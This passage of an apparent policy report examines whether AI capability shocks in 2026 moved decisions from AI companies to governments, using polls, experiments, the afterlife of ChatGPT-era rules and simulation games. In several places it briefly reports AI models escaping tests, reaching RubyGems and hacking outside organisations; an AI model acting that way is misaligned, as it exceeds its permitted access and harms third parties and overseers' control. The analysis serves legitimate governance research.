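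This is consistent with the polls in which hardly anyone names AI, because the questions differ. A voter can call prices, healthcare, corruption and data centres all major factors, but can name only one as the most important. CBS News noted that data centres were not the most important issue.

People can also oppose data centres without wanting someone else to decide about AI models. In September, UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) reported that 65% of 1,000 Americans opposed a data centre in their own community and 11% supported one. When the pollsters asked people to explain their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment or natural resources, 15% land use and local disruption, and 10% utility bills. Only 13% mentioned general distrust of AI and the industry. A company that used less water and paid for its own power could therefore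 answer many objections without giving up any say over its models.

Party loyalty limited the effect of opposition to data centres on votes. Most people who opposed data centres voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed them, but still voted mainly for Republicans. In Ohio, where data centres were a campaign issue, the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted, and opponents of local data centres voted for Brown, according to CBS News (2026). Brown also led among independents and people who rated the economy badly, so we cannot tell from the exit poll how many votes the issue changed.

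It may have changed what politicians expect, though. In April, *The Canvass*, a survey by the news outlet Punchbowl News, asked senior congressional staff which issues would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% put AI or data centres among the top three, while 93% included inflation. Staff who expect voters to ignore an issue have little reason to spend their employer's time on it. After November, they have evidence that at least one part of the AI issue can come up in campaigns.

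### Whether the shocks of 2026 changed opinion

Asking the same question before and after an event is a better test of its effect than a single poll taken afterwards. *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026), from the progressive polling group Navigator Research, reports whether Americans viewed AI favourably in both September and October. The UMass pollsters asked in March and September about President Trump's handling of AI. The table sets these questions beside those from Gallup, Echelon and Quinnipiac.

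| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer | Shock between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology is the country's most important problem | Under 0.5% in March | 1% in April, under 0.5% in May | Mythos |
| Same question | Under 0.5% in July | 1% in August | OpenAI accident |
| Same question | 1% in August | 1% in September | Warnings |
| AI is the biggest or second-biggest issue | 4% in June | 4% in July | Possibly the accident |
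| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | About the same in March | 53% in September | All three |
| Trump has handled AI poorly | 50% in March | 57% in September | Mythos and the accident |
| Unfavourable view of AI | 51% in September | 45% in October | Later warnings and the White House accord |

The changes in Gallup's figures are too small to distinguish from chance. In a sample of 1,200, a rise from under 0.5% to 1% is perhaps half a dozen people. Many people also answered Gallup's April survey before they could have heard of Mythos, because the survey ran from April 1 to 15 and Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7. Voters in Echelon's July poll may have answered before OpenAI's disclosure on July 21.

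Answers to the same Gallup question do change after other shocks. Almost nobody named war in the Middle East in February. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of that month, 5% named it in March and 8% in April. Mentions of fuel prices rose from under 0.5% to 4% by May. The lack of movement on AI is therefore informative, because answers can change within weeks of an event that affects people's lives. Mentions of the war fell to 3% by July, as Downs's account of fading attention would predict, but rose again to 7% in September.

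Answers to the harm question in the Quinnipiac poll hardly changed between March and September, despite an accident, several public warnings and the Mythos announcement. One explanation is that people who were going to worry about AI already did. Another is that the question is about day-to-day life, which the events of 2026 didn't change much for most people. Someone could become far more worried about human extinction and still find AI useful for everyday tasks such as planning a holiday.

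Answers to two of the questions did change, but the changes give little support to the idea that shocks steadily increase pressure for limits. In Navigator's polls, opinion of AI improved after September, from 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable to 46% and 45%. Republican opinion changed more than that of the public as a whole. Republicans' net favourability (favourable minus unfavourable) was +17 points in December 2025, −1 in September and +15 in October. The September warnings may have alarmed Republicans briefly, until Trump called the danger a hoax and the companies signed his accord. But poll subgroups are small, so chance may explain some of the swing.

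The fall in ratings of Trump's handling of AI could mostly reflect what people think of Trump overall. About a third of Americans approved of his work as president in both the July Pew survey and a September Quinnipiac poll. Nearly the same share approved of his handling of AI, with 31% in the AP-NORC poll and 33% in Navigator's. People who have not thought much about an issue often judge a president's performance on it by what they think of the president.

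### What experiments add

Polls taken before and after an event cannot separate its effect from everything else in the news. Experiments avoid this problem by showing randomly chosen people different information and then asking all of them the same questions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits.

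Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, which remained the larger worry throughout. This suggests that coverage of a frightening jump in AI capability could raise public concern, but people would still care more about problems they can already see.

The experiments measured concern about AI, but not how people ranked it against other issues or how they would vote. They also showed headlines to people who might otherwise have ignored them, and measured the effect immediately. The effects of political messages often fade quickly. Alan Gerber and colleagues (2011) tested television advertisements in a campaign for governor of Texas and found that most of the effect disappeared within about a week. Researchers could test the second forecast more directly by showing one group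 a report of a harmless AI advance, another a report of an accident and a third neither. They would then ask everyone which issue would decide their vote, and ask again a month later.

### How wording changes the answer

Pew tested question wording in its July survey. It randomly split respondents into two halves and asked both which one issue they wanted candidates to discuss. The first half answered in their own words, while the second chose from a list of five issues or wrote in another.

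| | Own words | From a list |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 27% | 47% |
| Healthcare | 4% | 19% |
| Technology or AI | 2% | Not on the list |
| No answer or not sure | 27% | 2% |

People chose healthcare almost five times as often when they could see it on a list, although nothing about the country differed between the two halves. Many people evidently have no issue in mind until someone suggests a few. A pollster who put AI on a short list might therefore find much more interest in it than Pew did, and a newspaper could report the difference as a surge.

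The answer options a poll offers also affect which party people seem to trust on AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), a September survey of registered voters, found that 42% thought Democrats would do a better job on AI and 29% thought Republicans would. The pollsters recorded "no difference" only if voters volunteered it. In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats led by just 23% to 21%, and 39% said neither party could be trusted. In Navigator's poll, Democrats led by 32% to 23%, and 44% trusted neither party or were unsure.

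The Democrats' 13-point lead on AI in the Quinnipiac poll is close to their 12-point lead on which party voters wanted to control the House. Many voters probably chose a party first and then rated it better on AI. But 16% had no opinion on which party was better on AI, compared with 4% to 6% on the other six issues in the poll.

People will also give opinions on things they know nothing about. In a 1980 study, George Bishop and colleagues asked people about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third offered an opinion. Many people know little about the AI industry. In October, 83% of people in Navigator's poll were unfamiliar with Dario Amodei and 65% with Sam Altman, although both had been in the news for weeks. Pollsters asking about licensing, audits or overriding state laws would be asking for opinions that many people have never formed.

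The finding that 86% support safety standards is more reliable, because several pollsters have found large majorities for caution using different wording. But the question mentioned only one drawback, slower development, and left out arguments that opponents would raise in a real campaign, such as the risk of losing a lead to China. The question on guardrails in the September voter poll has a similar weakness. It found that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails, but voters judge candidates on more than one issue, and most Republicans who opposed data centres still voted for their party.

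### Who people think should decide

Pollsters more often ask whether AI needs rules than who should write or enforce them. In the 2025 Gallup poll, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, a larger share than wanted the government or the companies to do it. That preference could lead to a law requiring outside audits, but the assessors Anthropic and OpenAI have already invited in might also satisfy it, so it doesn't clearly favour legislatures.

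Congress is in a poor position to claim the role of deciding about AI. In Pew's July survey, 25% of Americans had a favourable view of Congress and 72% an unfavourable one. On policies to deal with AI, 51% agreed with neither party. That leaves room for a president to do so instead.

British opinion is friendlier to regulators. In late 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, surveyed more than 3,500 people in the UK. 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. Two years later, Britain still has no law giving them that power over frontier models, which shows that even a popular measure can be delayed for a long time when no group is pressing urgently for it.

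Trust in government to regulate AI varies widely between countries. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, 89% of respondents in India trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% in the United States, where 47% did not. An Indian government that took decisions away from AI companies after a jump would probably meet less public suspicion than an American one, but the most capable labs are in the United States and China. Like the British survey, this one came before the shocks of 2026.

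The polls support the forecast that the companies would go on deciding. Most Americans already want limits on AI, but for a jump in capability to change who decides, it would have to make AI matter more to them than prices, healthcare and war. None of the three shocks in 2026 came close to doing that. A jump that quickly put many people out of work would have a better chance, because it would make AI part of the issue that voters already put first. Even then, voters might ask politicians for jobs and income support and leave the labs to decide what to train.

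## Whether a shift of authority lasts

The forecasts disagree about how long the change would last if a jump did move some decisions away from the companies. Attention to most problems fades, and the companies might then regain the authority they had lost. The shocks of 2026 are too recent to show whether this happens. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a better test, because governments have had four years to keep, change or drop their responses to it.

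### What became of the response to ChatGPT

By the end of 2023, the US president had signed an order on AI, Britain had held an international summit, and the European Union had agreed on rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

President Biden's order of October 30, 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the Commerce Department when they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That was perhaps five times as many as OpenAI had used for GPT-4. Companies also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found. The order did not give officials the power to block a model.

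Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, so its reporting duties lasted less than 15 months. His administration called them "unnecessarily burdensome", according to the news site PPC Land. Within 17 months, the administration wanted the early government access to frontier models that it had rejected, and it issued a voluntary testing order in June 2026. Companies can refuse the new tests, which cover only hacking, so PPC Land goes too far in describing the order as a full circle.

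In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed to a declaration that the most capable AI models might do catastrophic harm. The declaration was not binding, and later summits focused less on safety. The Paris summit in February 2025 was mainly about investment, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its final statement. The government testing institutes that both countries announced around the time of Bletchley have lasted better. The British institute survived a change of government in 2024 and the American one a change of president in 2025, although both dropped the word "safety" from their names.

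The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, mainly to regulate "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing. The release of ChatGPT helped persuade legislators to add duties for the developers of the underlying models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models as late as November 2023, but negotiators reached a deal the next month. Developers must document their models. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

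These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, according to the law firm Cooley. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on schedule a year later and can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It kept the duties for general-purpose models and extended the authority of the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces them, to some AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. But it removed the Commission's power to approve industry codes of practice through a formal legal act, which could have given a code force across the EU.

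| Response to ChatGPT | Legal form | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US reporting duties | Executive order | Revoked; a voluntary testing scheme since June 2026 |
| US testing centre | Part of the Commerce Department, with no statute of its own | Still testing, under its third name |
| British testing institute | Government body, with no statute of its own | Still testing, by agreement with companies |
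| Bletchley summit | Voluntary declaration | Later summits gave safety a smaller place |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Statute | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |

### Why the European model rules survived

Legal form explains much of the difference. Trump needed only a signature to undo Biden's order. An EU regulation can change only if the Commission proposes an amendment and the European Parliament and member governments agree to it. This process took from November 2025 to July 2026, even though industry and many governments wanted the change.

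The same amendment delayed the high-risk rules but not the model rules. Both were in one statute, so the form of the law cannot explain the difference. The most likely reason is that different companies bear the cost of complying. The high-risk rules apply to a great many European companies, and they depended on technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. The model rules apply to a much smaller group of developers, the largest of them American or Chinese, and one office in Brussels enforces them. European politicians had little to gain by relaxing the rules for OpenAI, and Mythos may also have made them reluctant to do so. The Hugging Face accident cannot have influenced them, because they adopted the amendment on July 8, almost two weeks before OpenAI's disclosure.

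Biden's order had weaker protection. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it, so its survival depended on one election. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports, and by then a Senate committee had approved a bill to write the testing centre into law. Neither was finished before Trump took office, though either would probably have taken him longer to undo than the order did.

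A rule can also remain law without shifting much authority. On August 24, 2026, the AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On September 11, a Commission spokesman told the companies to "get their house in order" and said the EU could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

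Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers those accidents, as Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The act is a product law that centers on when a company puts something on the market, and some of the models were still in testing. The Commission says the duties run from the start of pretraining until a model's retirement, but a legal scholar in Brussels quoted by Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* sees no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply before release. A law can last and still fit the next shock poorly. Legislators wrote the model rules in response to ChatGPT, a product anyone could use, but the accidents of 2026 happened inside companies.

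Soares also writes that OpenAI did not file a required report about an accident in May, when its models escaped a test and reached RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The reporting duty already applied, but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

The AI Office may also be too small. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reports that it was adding 38 people as enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, describes criticism in October that the Commission was enforcing the act too slowly and had provided too few resources.

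### How much power remains after a crisis

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government grew during the twentieth century largely through wars and depressions. Officials take on new powers in a crisis and give up most but not all of them afterwards, so they enter the next crisis with more power than they had before the last one. Higgs called this the ratchet effect.

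Federal spending rose from about 10% of the American economy in 1940 to about 43% in 1944, then fell to about 11% by 1948. On that measure the government kept only about a twentieth of its wartime growth. Higgs thought spending was a poor measure, because a government can also grow by gaining authority over decisions that private owners used to make. For example, the government ran the railways from the end of 1917 until 1920, and the law that returned them to their owners also gave the federal regulator new powers over rates and mergers.

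The American response to ChatGPT follows this pattern on a small scale. The reporting duties ended, but the testing centre remained, along with its agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When Mythos alarmed officials in 2026, they signed similar agreements with three more companies within a month, which would have been much harder without the centre and its trained staff. If the pattern continues, officials will rarely switch off a model, the strongest power they had in June 2026, but will still expect early access to new ones.

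When an agency outlives an emergency, the emergency may have mattered less than it seems, because the government might have created the agency anyway. Britain and the United States would probably have had some way of testing AI models by 2026 even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The agency may also have too little power to matter. If a testing centre cannot block a model's release, the company still decides whether to release it.

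### Whether people want less once governments do more

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat in a 1995 article, because people ask for more of a policy when they have less than they want and stop asking as government provides it. In his model, R = P* − P, where P* is the amount of a policy people want, P is the amount they have, and R is how much more they would like.

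Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how strict AI rules are. If people want 7 and have 2, then R, the difference, is 5. If Congress passes a law that raises strictness to 6, R falls to 1. A frightening jump in AI capability might then raise what people want from 7 to 9, but R would still be only 3. The public would be more worried than before the law but would put less pressure on Congress.

Wlezien tested the idea by comparing survey answers with American budgets from the 1970s to the early 1990s. When Congress gave more money to defence, fewer people wanted further increases, and he found a similar pattern for social programmes taken together. The best-known swing came under President Reagan. In early 1981, about half of Americans told Gallup that the country spent too little on defence. By late 1982, after large spending increases, fewer than one in five said so.

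The public can respond only to policies it knows about, and few people know what governments do about AI. Stuart Soroka and Wlezien found in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010) that the public responds more weakly where national and regional governments share responsibility, because it is harder to tell who has done what. Americans face that problem with AI, and the federal testing framework is also secret. In Pew surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, so revoking Biden's executive order on AI seems to have made little difference. The question was about AI itself rather than rules for it, but the results suggest that concern can outlast news coverage without protecting a policy.

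Politicians can also lower public demand for rules without passing any. If people believe that the White House accord of September 2026 put the companies under control, they may stop asking for a law. Public opinion of AI improved in the weeks after the accord, but many other things could explain that.

### Who defends a rule after it passes

A policy can also create its own supporters, an effect political scientists call policy feedback. Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) traces this in Social Security, the American public pension. As payments grew, older people had more money and time for politics and more reason to take part. They became some of the country's most active voters and wrote to Congress when politicians proposed cuts.

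In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik compared reforms that lasted with reforms that did not. In 1978 Congress ended federal control of airline routes and fares, and it later closed the agency responsible. Airlines then bought aircraft and built networks that depended on the new system, so few people wanted to go back. Congress also removed many tax breaks in 1986, but left lobbyists and committees free to ask for new ones, and the breaks gradually returned.

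Passing a statute doesn't guarantee that a shift of authority will last. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, to cover very large medical bills, and charged better-off pensioners extra for it. Many of them were furious, and Congress repealed most of the law after 17 months, only slightly longer than Biden's AI order lasted.

AI safety rules have no obvious group to defend them the way pensioners defend pensions, because people seldom notice a disaster that a rule prevented. The most reliable defenders of these rules may be the people who work with them. Mätzler describes a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel through which firms that build on someone else's model can report problems. He is a founder of a firm that represents model developers under the act, so his business benefits if the act survives. Companies that have paid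 to comply have a reason to oppose repeal if it would let a careless competitor save money.

By this reasoning, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, might last longer than its modest powers suggest. It would create a profession of accredited auditors, with clients, income and a trade association, who would have reason to defend it. A power to shut models down would create few such defenders unless officials used it often.

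### What the simulation games add

Only one AI shock so far has had a long aftermath, so some researchers have used games to explore others. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years, in which a team chooses two policy actions and divides up its AI research. The teams compete to build "radically transformative" AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

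Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. The groups included university courses, think tanks, four AI companies and two insurers. Five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people already worry about AI. In at least ten sessions, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. The paper's list of groups includes no legislature or government department, although three sessions fall under "other".

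Government teams were usually slow and reacted to problems that companies had already caused. In some sessions they took strong action on safety early, then turned to other goals. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president often broke up existing agreements. The US government rarely nationalized a company fully. It more often formed a partnership with one, and the company often kept the final decision on deploying its most powerful system while the state protected it.

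In almost every session, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the chance to wait for safety reasons, but no team waited. AI became the decisive issue in a presidential election in only a few games, and only near the end.

These results fit the forecast that companies would keep deciding, but they are weak evidence because the designers built some of them into the rules. The game makes companies race ahead unless governments act early. It also allows only two policy actions per turn, which makes attention scarce, so attention was likely to drift. When an American team tried to nationalize a company, the facilitator required it to pass extra checks representing Congress and the courts. The players who declined to wait also had to meet goals to win.

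The researchers' methods add to the problem. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper, and they filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They acknowledge these limits. They also found that even American players struggled to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president, which makes the pattern after elections less reliable.

The games are more useful as a list of things to watch for. All the sessions took place before the 2024 election, and Trump's revocation of Biden's order followed the pattern they had shown, though the Republican platform had made that predictable. Few would have predicted that he would want early access to models a year later. The real companies have also been more cautious than the players. OpenAI shelved a model in 2026 after poor results in safety tests, although neither company yet faced the game's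 final choice.

### What repeated shocks would do

Downs's cycle of alarm and boredom describes one problem at a time. Rapid AI progress could produce a new shock before interest in the last one has gone. Suppose each shock adds 100 points of public attention, and attention halves every month. If shocks come a year apart, attention is close to zero when the next one arrives. If they come every two months, attention never falls below 25, and the peaks rise to about 133. The public would then stay interested for the whole time a legislature needed to pass a law, even if that took ten months.

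People may also get used to shocks. If each shock in the same example adds 20% less attention than the one before, the sixth peak is only about 48, less than half the first. Attention would then fade even as AI became more dangerous.

The evidence from 2026 on whether attention to AI fades is mixed. Members of Congress reacted as quickly to the September warnings as to OpenAI's accident in July, so they had not tired of the subject. But AI ranked so low among the public's concerns throughout the year that public attention could hardly have fallen further.

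Accidents also became less unusual. Ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, and in September Google said one of its models had entered the systems of three companies. A fourth such announcement may not make the front page. But repeated accidents can hold a regulator's attention, because its staff have to look into each case. By October the EU was investigating two companies, which made the accidents harder to dismiss as one firm's bad luck.

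Anna Petherick and colleagues (2021) studied surveys from 14 countries and found that, as the Covid-19 pandemic went on, people gradually kept less distance from one another but continued to wear masks, which took less effort. Governments and labs might behave similarly after a run of AI shocks, continuing with easier measures such as tests and incident reports while giving up harder ones such as delayed releases.

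Fast progress also makes existing rules outdated sooner. In Wlezien's terms, each advance can raise the amount of regulation people want while the amount they have stays the same, which should keep up the pressure for more. But legislators would have to notice the gap, and in the games, governments were usually dealing with problems from the previous generation of AI.

The American evidence favours the forecast that the companies would go on deciding. The reporting duties Biden imposed ended with his presidency, and a later president could undo most of the authority that officials gained in 2026 just as easily. The European evidence gives some support to the forecast that legislatures would take charge, because the rules on AI models outlasted the alarm over ChatGPT and survived an effort to simplify the law. Those rules gave a regulator lasting authority over testing and release, although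 lawyers still dispute whether that authority covers unreleased models.
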